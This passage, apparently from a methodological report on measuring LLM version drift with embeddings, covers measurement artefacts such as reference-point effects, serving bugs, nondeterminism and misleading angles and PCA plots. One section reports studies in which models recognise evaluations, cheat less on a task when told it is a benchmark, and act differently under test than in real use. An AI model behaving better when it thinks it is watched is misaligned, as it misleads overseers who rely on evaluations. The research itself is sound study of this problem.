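The 3 September jump is the strangest because it appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was prominent for questions about election predictions and exit polls, but not for questions about the election process. The change in wording was slight. Before the jump, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by gender, saying that an accurate prediction was "not possible". Afterwards it apologised first, then declined for much the same reasons.

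Cen and colleagues requested a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its weights should not have changed. They suggest that developers may sometimes have adjusted their safeguards in response to events, which could explain why two companies' models changed on the same day. A change in the researchers' code seems at least as likely. The study's Perplexity model also changed from one named version to another on 3 September, which probably required an edit to the code that sent the questions. An accidental change to the wording of some questions would explain why only certain categories shifted. It explains less easily why Gemini showed no jump, although Gemini's answers varied so much from day to day that a small jump could have gone undetected.

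The published curves have shaded bands two standard errors wide on each side, which Cen and colleagues warn against reading as confidence intervals. They calculated the standard errors across questions, so the bands show how much the questions differ, not how much a curve would move if someone repeated the survey on the same day. In one passage they nevertheless call the shifts "statistically significant", which the bands can't establish. The persistence of the new wording is better evidence that the shifts weren't random, because random variation would have come and gone.

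### How the reference point alters the jumps

The size and direction of each jump also depend on when it happened, because the reference average includes answers from both before and after the change.

Suppose that a model's answer to a question has the embedding u until a single lasting change, and v from then on. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is c. If the change comes after a fraction f of the period, the average is

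m = f·u + (1 − f)·v

The dot product of m with the old answer is f + (1 − f)c, and with the new answer it is fc + (1 − f). Dividing each by the length of m gives the two cosines. Subtracting the second from the first gives

rise in cosine distance = (2f − 1)(1 − c) / ||m||

The distance rises if the change comes late, because the average is then closer to the old answers, and falls if the change comes early, because the average is then closer to the new ones. A change of any size produces no jump if it comes exactly halfway through. Averaging over many questions doesn't help, because f is the same for all of them.

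The study lasted 113 days, so its midpoint was 17 September. The table shows how a change of fixed size, with c = 0.9, would look on each of the three dates. The last column uses the first day's answer as the reference instead.

| First day of new answers | Days before it | f | Change in distance from the overall average | Change in distance from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 42 | 0.37 | −0.026 | +0.100 |
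| 24 September | 63 | 0.56 | +0.012 | +0.100 |
| 2 October | 71 | 0.63 | +0.026 | +0.100 |

The same change, measured from the overall average, looks less than half as large on 24 September as on the other two dates, and on 3 September it is in the opposite direction. The result also depends on when the study ends. If it had ended on 14 October, the 3 September change would have come halfway through, after 42 of 84 days, and the curve would not have jumped.

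Cen and colleagues caution that the magnitudes of their distances aren't meaningful, so they plot the models separately. The direction of a change is no easier to interpret. They call the plotted values similarities in the caption of their main figure but distances in the text, and a rise in similarity is a fall in distance.

GPT-4o is more complicated because its curves jumped on both 3 September and 2 October. Suppose its answers moved from u to v and then to w, with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair, and stayed at these positions for 42, 29 and 42 days. The distance from the average would rise by 0.012 on 3 September, where a single change would have made it fall, and then drop by 0.012 on 2 October. The curve would return to its starting value, as if the second update had undone the first, even though w is as far from u as v is.

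Measuring every distance from the first day would show the first of these changes at full size but miss the second, because v and w are equally far from u. It would also make every later distance depend on one day's answers. Comparing the average answer in the weeks just before each date with the average in the weeks just after would avoid both problems. Cen and colleagues have published their dataset, so other researchers could make this comparison for all three jumps.

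### Changes in how a company serves a model

In April 2024, some customers complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that thousands of servers were all loading the same unchanging file and running the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", he wrote in the statement, which the blogger Willison reproduced.

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently degraded Claude's answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one fault sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted some of the output, and the third was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic runs Claude on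 three hardware platforms, so a fault can affect only some requests. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that one fault also affected an older model, Opus 3.

When only some requests are misrouted, the measured shift is diluted. If a share w of requests goes to servers whose answers differ by an average of δ, the overall average moves by wδ. With w at 16% and δ at 0.5, it moves by 0.08. An analyst who collected answers during the worst hour might mistake this for a small, general change in the model, when most answers were unaffected and a few were very different. Reading the individual answers, or plotting how far each one moved, would reveal this pattern.

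Answers at temperature zero still vary even when nothing has gone wrong, partly because of rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right and rounds at each step, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch can affect the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

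*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, a January 2026 study, measured this by running each prompt 30 times on two models at temperature zero and dividing the number of different answers by the number of runs. The average was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's interface, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, run locally. Those figures correspond to about seven and about three different answers per prompt, while a perfectly repeatable model would give one answer and score 0.03. The Llama result is surprising because the model handled one request at a time with fixed random seeds, and earlier research cited in the study found that local models can repeat themselves exactly under such conditions.

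The average overlap between two answers, meaning the share of all their words that appear in both, was 0.89 for GPT-4o mini and 0.97 for Llama. The study didn't use embeddings, so it doesn't show how far this variation would move a version's position, which null runs would measure directly. The study also found that replacing a few words in the prompt with synonyms reduced GPT-4o mini's overlap from 0.89 to 0.63. This makes it more plausible that a minor edit to the questions caused the 3 September jump in the election study.

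Random variation mostly adds noise, whereas a new default setting or a hidden instruction can produce a lasting shift. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
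- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use of the tool or in its evaluations. Customers who sent requests directly through the API, as most version-tracking studies do, were unaffected, so a study of the API would have missed the decline that users of the coding tool experienced.

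The length instruction especially complicates version comparisons because Anthropic introduced it on 16 April, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write more than its predecessor, but an analyst who compared the old model before that date with the new one just afterwards could have missed this, because the instruction to write less could have offset the difference. The instruction also applied to the older Opus 4.6, so querying both models at the same time would have kept it constant.

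Researchers can cause similar problems with their own limits. Cen and colleagues asked for answers of no more than 100 words and, to save money, cut off every answer after 128 tokens. The models with web access often began by restating the question and ran out of tokens before answering it. This made their answers look artificially alike, which may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jumps disappeared when it had web access. GPT-4o with web access showed a jump in mid-October, when more of its answers were incomplete, so the token limit may have caused that jump.

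A change of encoder would also move every vector, even if the answers were identical. An analyst might not notice the change if a company updated a hosted embedding model without changing its name. Cen and colleagues avoided this risk by using an encoder that anyone can download and keep. Analysts who rely on a hosted encoder can embed some saved answers again and check that the vectors match the old ones.

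Whether serving changes count as errors depends on the purpose of the study. A customer whose product has stopped working needs to know about a misrouted request as much as about a retrained model, but for a researcher studying the effect of a developer's new training method, the misrouted request would be a source of error. Cen and colleagues queried the OpenAI and Google models under names that point to the latest snapshot, so a jump in one of those models could come from new weights or from a change in serving.

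### Models that recognise a test

A shift may also come from the model itself but not occur in ordinary use. Many recent models can detect when someone is testing them. If a new version detects tests more often, or responds to them differently, its answers to a fixed set of test prompts may change more than its answers to customers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

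Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give the wrong trend in how often it recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An analyst who removed every answer that mentioned a test would therefore remove fewer of the new model's answers, even though it recognised tests more often.

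Recognition matters to a comparison only if it changes the answers. Let x be a version's average position in ordinary use, and let d be the amount by which its answers shift when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the prompts, its measured position is x + a·d. Writing x′, a′ and d′ for the new version, the measured displacement is

(x′ − x) + (a′d′ − a·d)

The first part is the change that customers would experience, and the second comes from the testing. If both versions react the same way, a rise in recognition from 72% to 80% adds only 0.08d. The second part can be much larger if the versions react differently.

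*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the measured difference between two model versions sometimes depends on the wording of the prompt. Its experiment gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%, and by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The newer model therefore cheated 23 points less than the older one without the line and 46 points less with it. The post describes these results as very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

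In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during automated audits. The company found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

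*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles less successfully in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect. A correct description moved the success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. This may help to explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

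These experiments involved agents carrying out tasks, whereas most embedding studies ask single questions. Signs of a test probably have little effect on a model's answer about the date of an election, but they are more likely to affect its answer to a question that invites dangerous advice, where a misleading comparison would matter most. An analyst can estimate the effect by sending such prompts to both versions with and without a sentence about the purpose of the test. If the sentence changes the two versions' answers by different amounts, part of the measured shift between them may not appear in ordinary use.

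## What the angle between two version changes shows

When two successive updates are unrelated, the angle between them is usually not 90°, because the same measurement of the middle version is the end of one displacement and the start of the next. An analyst who assumes it would be 90° may conclude from an angle of 30° that the developer kept moving the model the same way, or from an angle of 120° that the second update partly undid the first.

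### Angles from a model that has not changed

Suppose an analyst measures one unchanged version three times and labels the results A, B and C. Each measured position is the true position plus an error. The errors, e_A, e_B and e_C, are independent, and each has an expected squared size of s². The true position cancels when the analyst subtracts, so the displacements are e_B − e_A and e_C − e_B. Their dot product is

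(e_B − e_A)·(e_C − e_B) = e_B·e_C − e_B·e_B − e_A·e_C + e_A·e_B

Products of different errors average zero, so the expected dot product of the two displacements is −s². Each displacement has an expected squared length of 2s². If the noise spreads over many dimensions, the dot product and the squared lengths stay close to these values, and the cosine is close to −s²/2s² = −1/2. That is an angle of 120°, which looks like a partial reversal even though the model did not change. The angle arises because the error in B is added in the first displacement and subtracted in the second.

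Measuring both changes from a common baseline has the opposite effect and makes B and C seem to have moved in similar directions. The displacements from A to B and from A to C both contain −e_A, so their expected dot product is +s² and their cosine is close to +1/2, which is an angle of about 60°. *When normalization induces correlation* shows the same effect with single numbers instead of vectors, in a simulation of three independent variables for 1,000 individuals. Subtracting the third variable from each of the other two raised the correlation between those two from about 0 to about 0.5.

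The expected cosine is zero, and the angle 90°, only if no answer is used to calculate both displacements. For successive releases, this requires two separate samples of answers from B, one for each displacement.

All three measurements of the unchanged version are about the same distance apart, so they form a roughly equilateral triangle. Its angles are about 60°, and a path around it turns by about 120° at each corner. Lines from its centre to the corners are also about 120° apart, which affects analysts who subtract the average of all versions before comparing directions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* sorted the agents' posts into three age groups at each observation and subtracted the overall average from each group's average. Over 210 observations, the angles between the groups averaged 120.0°, while random vectors of the same lengths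 averaged about 90°. The paper attributes this to the centring, since three vectors of equal length that add up to zero must be 120° apart, whatever they represent. For n centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), so five versions would have an average cosine of −0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 104°.

The −1/2 also assumes that all three versions are equally noisy. If the middle version's answers vary more, so that its s² is four times that of each neighbour, the expected cosine falls to −4/5, an angle of 143°. Less consistent answers from the middle version can therefore make the change in direction look larger.

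### The same artefact in other fields

Ecologists have found false reversals in animal tracking data. Hurford (2009), in *GPS Measurement Error Gives Rise to Spurious 180° Turning Angles*, hung a GPS collar from a rope for a month and calculated 379 turning angles from its recorded positions. The angles centred on 180°, as if the collar kept turning back on itself. When measurement error alone produces the angles, they vary widely in two dimensions and 180° is the most likely value, but in many dimensions nearly all of them are close to 120°.

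Data from a collar on a wild wolf showed the same excess of reversals. Keeping only steps longer than 20 metres, about five times the typical position error, removed the excess, but keeping only the more accurate satellite fixes didn't. This suggests that in version tracking, angles between large changes can be trusted even when angles between small ones can't.

Evolutionary biologists face this problem when they ask whether genetic change continues or reverses an organism's immediate response to a new environment. Ho and Zhang (2018), in *Evolutionary adaptations to new environments generally reverse plastic phenotypic changes*, found that reversals were more common in virtually every case they examined. The immediate response is the change from the first measurement to the second, and the genetic change is the change from the second to the third, so both depend on the second measurement.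 If someone measures the activity of an unchanged gene three times, random error will make the second measurement the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time, and the gene will seem to reverse. Ho and Zhang may still be right, but the reversal rate has to exceed two-thirds, rather than one-half, to support their conclusion.

Gunderson and Revell (2022) simulated a related question and found that this kind of artefact was pervasive and could create false support for an evolutionary hypothesis. One remedy is to measure the two quantities separately. *Phenotypic plasticity is broadly adaptive across an elevation gradient*, a study of monkeyflowers, took each genetic line's average leaf shape from one experiment and its response to day length from another, so that the same measurement error could not affect both.

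### Drift, random walks and reversals

A model that does change produces angles that depend on how large the changes are relative to the noise. Suppose first that every release moves the model by the same displacement, of length v. The dot product of successive displacements gains v², and so does each squared length, so the cosine is close to

(v² − s²) / (v² + 2s²)

In a random walk, each update is independent of the last and has an expected squared length of w². The true steps add nothing to the expected dot product but do lengthen the displacements, which gives

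−s² / (w² + 2s²)

If the second update exactly undoes the first, as when OpenAI withdrew the over-agreeable GPT-4o, the cosine is −(v² + s²)/(v² + 2s²). The table gives the expected cosines and angles for these cases. In the last column, the analyst measures B twice, each time with noise s².

| What happened | Successive displacements | From a common baseline | From separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
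| No change | −0.50 (120°) | 0.50 (60°) | 0 (90°) |
| Steady drift, v² = s² | 0 (90°) | 0.71 (45°) | 0.33 (71°) |
| Steady drift, v² = 4s² | 0.50 (60°) | 0.87 (30°) | 0.67 (48°) |
| Steady drift, v² = 10s² | 0.75 (41°) | 0.94 (21°) | 0.83 (34°) |
| Random walk, w² = 4s² | −0.17 (100°) | 0.65 (50°) | 0 (90°) |
| Random walk, w² = 10s² | −0.08 (95°) | 0.68 (47°) | 0 (90°) |
| Complete reversal, v² = 4s² | −0.83 (146°) | 0.29 (73°) | −0.67 (132°) |

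An angle of 60° can come from a model that moves steadily in one direction or from one that hasn't moved at all, depending on how the analyst built the displacements. Steady drift can also produce an angle of 90° between successive displacements. Even when v² = 10s², so that each measured step is about 2.4 times the typical null-run distance, noise makes a straight path seem to bend by 41°.

The common baseline is the least useful of the three constructions. The change from A to C includes the change from A to B, so a random walk would give an angle of about 45° even without noise. Only the construction with separate samples gives 90° for both an unchanged model and a random walk, less than 90° for steady drift and more than 90° for a reversal.

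Physicists who track particles under a microscope use the random-walk result to measure the error in their position readings. *Covariance Distributions in Single Particle Tracking* (Bailey, Yan and colleagues, 2020) studies the movement of genes inside yeast nuclei. Apart from a correction for motion blur, the expected product of successive steps in a random walk is minus the squared position error. Adding twice this product to the squared step length therefore cancels the noise and leaves w². The method fails if there is also steady drift, because drift adds v² to both the squared step length and the product, so the sum becomes w² + 3v².

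Longer intervals can separate the three components. Devlin, Husmeier and Mackenzie (2019), in *Optimal estimation of drift and diffusion coefficients*, model a particle with steady drift, random steps and measurement error. Translated into the terms used for versions, the expected squared distance between two positions k releases apart is

k²v² + kw² + 2s²

Drift grows with the square of the interval and a random walk grows in proportion to it, while the noise stays the same. Devlin and colleagues tested the approach on simulations with 100 time steps, but model families have far fewer releases, so null runs are a more practical way to estimate s².

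### How far angles vary by chance

These are expected values, so an analyst also needs to know how far a single angle is likely to be from them. For two independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector points along axis 1. The cosine of the angle between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The second vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 384 dimensions this standard deviation is 0.051, so most angles are within about 3° of 90°.

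In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) make precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. This can hold for the displacements between versions, but not for the versions' positions in embedding space, which usually share a common direction.

The most useful account for analysing trajectories comes from evolutionary biology. Watanabe (2022), in *Detecting (non)parallel evolution in multidimensional spaces*, wrote it for researchers who compare the directions in which related populations have evolved. In two dimensions, all angles between random directions are equally likely. In three, angles near 90° are more common, for the same reason that a globe has more surface near the equator than near the poles, and the peak sharpens with every added dimension. If r is the cosine and k the number of dimensions,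 then

t = √(k − 1) × r / √(1 − r²)

follows a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value for any observed angle.

Watanabe applied this to data on stickleback fish from 13 pairs of lakes and streams. The original researchers had measured 84 traits, found an average angle of 81.1° between the pairs' displacements, and called them "nearly orthogonal". In Watanabe's reanalysis, with 76 effective dimensions, the average was 86.0°, still closer to parallel than expected by chance. This average hid departures from chance in both directions. Of the 78 angles, 38 were significantly closer to parallel than random directions would be, and 29 were significantly closer to opposite. Watanabe warns against comparing raw angles from spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and suggests using the standardised value √(k − 2) × (π/2 − θ) instead, where k is the number of dimensions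 and θ is the angle in radians. For random directions, this value is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 when k is large.

This test needs some adjustment for successive versions, because its null hypothesis is that the two displacements are independent, and successive displacements share a version. An unchanged model measured with a 384-dimensional encoder would typically give r = −0.5 and t = −11.3, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a reversal. Watanabe also notes that the angles in a set are not independent, so an analyst shouldn't run an ordinary t-test on their average. For example, five releases give four successive displacements and six angles between them, and three of those angles involve a shared version.

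### Effective dimension

The other assumption is that every dimension varies equally. In embeddings, a few directions usually carry much of the variation, so the length of the vector overstates how many dimensions there are. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise in a displacement, the effective dimension is

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The effective dimension is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. It equals d if all d directions vary equally, and 1 if one direction carries all the variance. If an encoder produces 1,536 numbers, and ten directions carry half the noise variance while the other 1,526 share the rest equally, the effective dimension is only about 40.

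The dot product of two independent noise displacements has variance tr(Σ²), and each displacement has a squared length of about tr Σ. The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths, so its standard deviation is about √tr(Σ²) / tr Σ, which equals 1/√d_eff.

Suppose two displacements from separate samples have a cosine of 0.2, an angle of 78°. With 1,536 equal dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine expected by chance is 0.026, so 0.2 is 7.8 standard deviations from zero and chance is not a plausible explanation. With an effective dimension of 30, the standard deviation is 0.18, so 0.2 is only 1.1 standard deviations from zero, and chance would produce a cosine at least that far from zero more than a quarter of the time.

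If the model has not changed, the cosine between successive displacements varies around −1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.75/√d_eff. With an effective dimension d_eff of 30, the angle would usually be between about 103° and 140°.

A small sample can make the estimate of d_eff too low, because N vectors can't vary around their average in more than N − 1 directions. With 20 answers, the estimate can't exceed 19. A more direct method is to take four independent samples of the same version and calculate the cosine between the displacement from the first to the second and the displacement from the third to the fourth. Repeating this with new samples gives a set of cosines whose standard deviation measures how much the cosine varies by chance, and this doesn't require Σ. If the standard deviation is 0.18, the effective dimension is about 1/0.18², or 31.

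Keeping the prompts separate in a table raises the effective dimension, because the noise in one prompt's answers is independent of the noise in another's. If each of 100 prompts has an effective dimension of 30, the table has 3,000, and the standard deviation of the cosine falls from 0.18 to 0.018. But the expected cosine between successive displacements of an unchanged model is still −1/2, so the smaller standard deviation makes the false reversal look more certain.

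### Removing the shared noise

The simplest remedy is to split the middle version's answers at random, using one half to end the first displacement and the other half to start the second. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full sample, so steady drift gives a cosine of v²/(v² + 3s²). With v² = 4s², this is 0.57, compared with 0.67 if each displacement had its own full sample of the middle version. Repeating the split many times and averaging the dot products can recover some precision. The halves should come from different sessions where possible, since a server fault that affected every answer in one session would otherwise enter both displacements.

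Splitting makes the expected dot product correct, but noise still inflates the lengths and pulls the cosine towards zero. To correct both, the analyst can estimate s² as half the average squared distance in null runs. For successive displacements D₁ and D₂ without a split,

corrected cosine = (D₁·D₂ + s²) / √((|D₁|² − 2s²)(|D₂|² − 2s²))

For steady drift with v² = 4s², the measured dot product of consecutive changes is 3s² and each squared length is 6s². The corrected cosine is (3s² + s²)/(6s² − 2s²) = 1, so the apparent 60° turn disappears. If both changes are measured from a common baseline, the corrected numerator is D₁·D₂ − s² instead. If the amount of noise differs between versions, the numerator uses the s² of the version the two changes share, and each 2s² becomes the sum of the s² values for the two versions that displacement connects.

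The correction fails when the changes are small. In the worked example with versions A, B and C, the angle between the two updates was 45° using single averages and 77° using tables, but the data support neither figure. For single averages, D₁·D₂ = 1, the squared lengths are 2 and 1, and s² = 0.25, so the corrected cosine is 1.25/√(1.5 × 0.5) = 1.44, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. For tables, the corrected distance from A to B is zero, so the change between them has no direction.

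The corrected dot product, D₁·D₂ + s², is safer to report in such cases because it involves no division. It estimates how much movement the two updates share, in units of squared distance. It should average zero when the analyst applies the whole procedure to three samples from the same version.

An interval should reflect the choice of prompts as well as the noise, so the analyst should resample whole prompts, as Kaplan did with stems. Resampling works well for the corrected dot product between tables, which is an average over prompts.

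With single averages, resampling adds the noise a second time. If every prompt shifts equally and v² = 4s², the measured cosine is 0.50, but the resampled cosines centre on (4 − 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.25. An interval covering the middle 95% of the resampled cosines would therefore be too low. To avoid this, the analyst can subtract the average difference between the resampled cosines and the original one, or use tables.

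### When an angle is informative

An angle is worth interpreting if both changes are well above the noise, no answer is used to calculate both, and the analyst knows how much the angle would vary by chance. Some comparisons meet the second condition without splitting the answers. For example, checking whether the updates to a company's small and large models went in the same direction involves four separate versions, so the two changes share no answers.

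Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison using lizards on four Caribbean islands in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*. Lizards on each island have evolved into similar types, such as twig dwellers and trunk dwellers. For pairs of types, the researchers measured the difference in 132 skeletal traits on each island and compared the directions of these differences between islands. The average angle was 54°. They tested each of the 53 angles against both 90° and 0°, and found that only one was indistinguishable from 90° and only five from 0°. The types had therefore evolved in related but rarely identical directions on different islands. A test against 90° alone would not have shown that the directions differed.

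The comparison with 90° can still mislead if real updates tend to vary along only a few directions. The effective dimension of the noise shows only how much angles vary when nothing has changed. The spread of angles between unrelated updates depends on the directions that updates usually take. Suppose most releases mainly change answer length. Two unrelated updates would then have a cosine near 1 if both lengthened answers, and near −1 if one lengthened them and the other shortened them. Either result could be far outside the range of the null runs and still be a coincidence. To find the right range, an analyst would need displacements from many unrelated updates, preferably from different developers.

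## What two-dimensional plots of model versions show

A trajectory's angles and distances on a two-dimensional plot can be very different from those in embedding space. Analysts who draw the plot with PCA usually report the share of the total variation that the two axes capture. With only a few versions this share is nearly always high, so a high share is weak evidence that the plot leaves little out.

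Two axes are enough to capture 100% of the variation among three versions, because n versions differ in at most n − 1 directions. This is true even if all three are samples from the same unchanged model.

### How PCA draws an aimless path

With four or more versions, it is useful to compare the plot with one of a random walk, which shows what to expect if the updates had no common direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) calculates this by correcting and extending an argument from *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017). The 2018 paper is about plots of a network's weights during training, but the calculation applies to any path.

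Suppose each update has an expected squared length of w², and the space has so many dimensions that any two updates are nearly at right angles. The weight of each principal component is an eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the versions' positions, measured from their average. Apart from the factor w², the inverse of this matrix does something simple to a list of numbers, one for each version. It doubles each number and subtracts the two neighbouring ones. (At each end of the list, it subtracts the only neighbour from the number itself.) For a cosine wave, this gives

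2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) × cos(θt)

which is the same wave multiplied by a constant. After a shift of half a step, the waves that also fit the rule at the ends have θ = πk/n, where k runs from 1 to n − 1. Component k therefore has the weight

w² / (2(1 − cos(πk/n)))

The weights add up to w²(n² − 1)/6. For five versions, the first weight is 2.62w² out of a total of 4w², or 65%. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein divide by the total before centring, which makes no difference to their limit for long paths but would give only 17% here.)

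| Share of the variation | 3 versions | 4 versions | 5 versions | 10 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, first axis | 75% | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Random walk, second axis | 25% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Unchanged version, each axis | 50% | 33% | 25% | 11% |

For very long walks, the first share approaches 6/π², or 61%, and the second approaches 15%. The last row is for repeated measurements of one unchanged version. Noise varies about equally in all directions, so each component holds about 1/(n − 1) of the variation. In practice, the first component holds somewhat more, because PCA sorts the components by size.

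Two axes therefore hold about 83.5% of the variation among five versions that wander aimlessly. The path also looks orderly. These are its expected positions on the plot, in units of one update:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | −0.97 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Second axis | 0.44 | −0.17 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.44 |

The first axis puts the releases in date order, although PCA doesn't use the dates. The second separates the middle release from the first and last, which bends the path into an arch. In the full space, every update turns 90° from the one before, but on the plot the turns are 27°, 63° and 27°. The plot also shortens each update to 71% of its true length but keeps the distance from the first release to the last at 97%, so the path looks much straighter than it is. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for steady progress with a turning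 point at release 3.

Measurement noise with variance s² adds s² to the weight of every axis. If the variance of each step in the random walk, w², is 4s², the two plotted axes account for 57% and 19% of the variation among five releases, so even a fairly noisy random walk produces a convincing arch.

If the first component explains well over 65% of the variance, the model may be drifting steadily. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-50-v2, and applied PCA to its weights at several stages. The components' shares of the variance generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, which they attribute to drift. But the first share also varies by chance. In simulations, Moore and Ahmed found that it varies more when there are fewer dimensions, although its average hardly changes. A share of 75% might therefore arise by chance when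 the effective dimension is low.

A developer may also aim every release at roughly the same character. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe a random walk in which each step also moves a fraction α of the way back towards a fixed target. If the walk starts at the target, it first behaves like an ordinary random walk, then wanders at a distance of about 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the target. With α = 0.1, that distance is 2.3 step lengths, and the walk takes about five steps to reach it. Five releases would be too few to distinguish a model that drifts this way from one that drifts freely.

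A two-dimensional map can predict new distances well even when the data come from a process with many more dimensions. Biologists have drawn two-dimensional maps of influenza evolution from laboratory measurements of how well antibodies against one strain work on another. The maps predicted held-out measurements well, and extra dimensions didn't help. Moore and Ahmed simulated the same kind of data from a random walk in 100 dimensions and got the same result. To tell whether the influenza data came from a process with few or many dimensions, they plotted the average squared distance between strains against the number of years separating them. A random walk in many dimensions gives a nearly straight line, as the influenza data did, and a walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to fit as well.

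### Waves and detours from smooth data

Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that PCA can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explain that this happens when the data are smooth in time or space, because PCA finds the most compact description of the data and slow waves describe smooth data efficiently. They also illustrate how little one can infer about the cause from the components, using three datasets with identical principal components, including a plain cloud of points and a drawing of a dinosaur.

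In version tracking, the analyst may create the smoothness by averaging. Suppose an analyst measures an unchanged model every day, with independent noise of variance s², and plots a seven-day moving average. Two averages k days apart share 7 − k days of answers, which cancel when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. The remaining days give an expected squared distance of 2ks²/49 for k up to 7, which grows in proportion to k, as in a random walk. Eight consecutive averages of an unchanged model would therefore form an arch, with 79% of the variation on two axes.

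A single change can also look like two. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes brain cells that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal, but at slightly different times because researchers recorded them in separate sessions. A signal shifted by a short time τ is approximately the original plus τ times its rate of change, so PCA finds an extra component that follows the rate of change. An update that reached some prompts a few days before others could have the same effect. The extra component would rise during the rollout and fall afterwards, which would look like a second, temporary change in the model.

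### False gaps between versions

Some plots show individual answers as dots, coloured by version. If the analyst chooses the axes by applying PCA to the version averages, the dots can form separate clusters even when the versions are identical. This surprised researchers in morphometrics, the measurement of biological shape, who often used the method to compare species. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, divided 120 simulated specimens at random into three groups of 40. The groups looked more distinct as the number of measurements rose from 12 to 360.

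Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, gives a more extreme case, with three groups of ten specimens and 300 independent measurements, each with a variance of 1. Every simulation produced three cleanly separated clusters at the corners of a nearly equilateral triangle. As in a null run, the groups come from the same distribution and their averages differ only by chance. The expected squared distance between two averages is 2 × 300/10 = 60, so they are about 7.7 apart. The plotted plane passes through all three averages, so it shows this distance in full. Individual specimens vary in all 300 directions, but the plane shows only two of them, so each cluster has a standard deviation of about 1 in each plotted direction.

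If each version gives r answers and the noise is spread equally over d directions, two identical versions appear about √(2d/r) standard deviations apart. With 30 directions and ten answers per version, the gap is 2.4 standard deviations, enough to suggest two groups. With 1,000 answers per version, it is 0.24 and the clusters overlap almost completely. The gap also shrinks with fewer directions, which fits Cardini and colleagues' finding of a weaker effect in real skull and jaw measurements, which are strongly correlated and so have a lower effective dimension.

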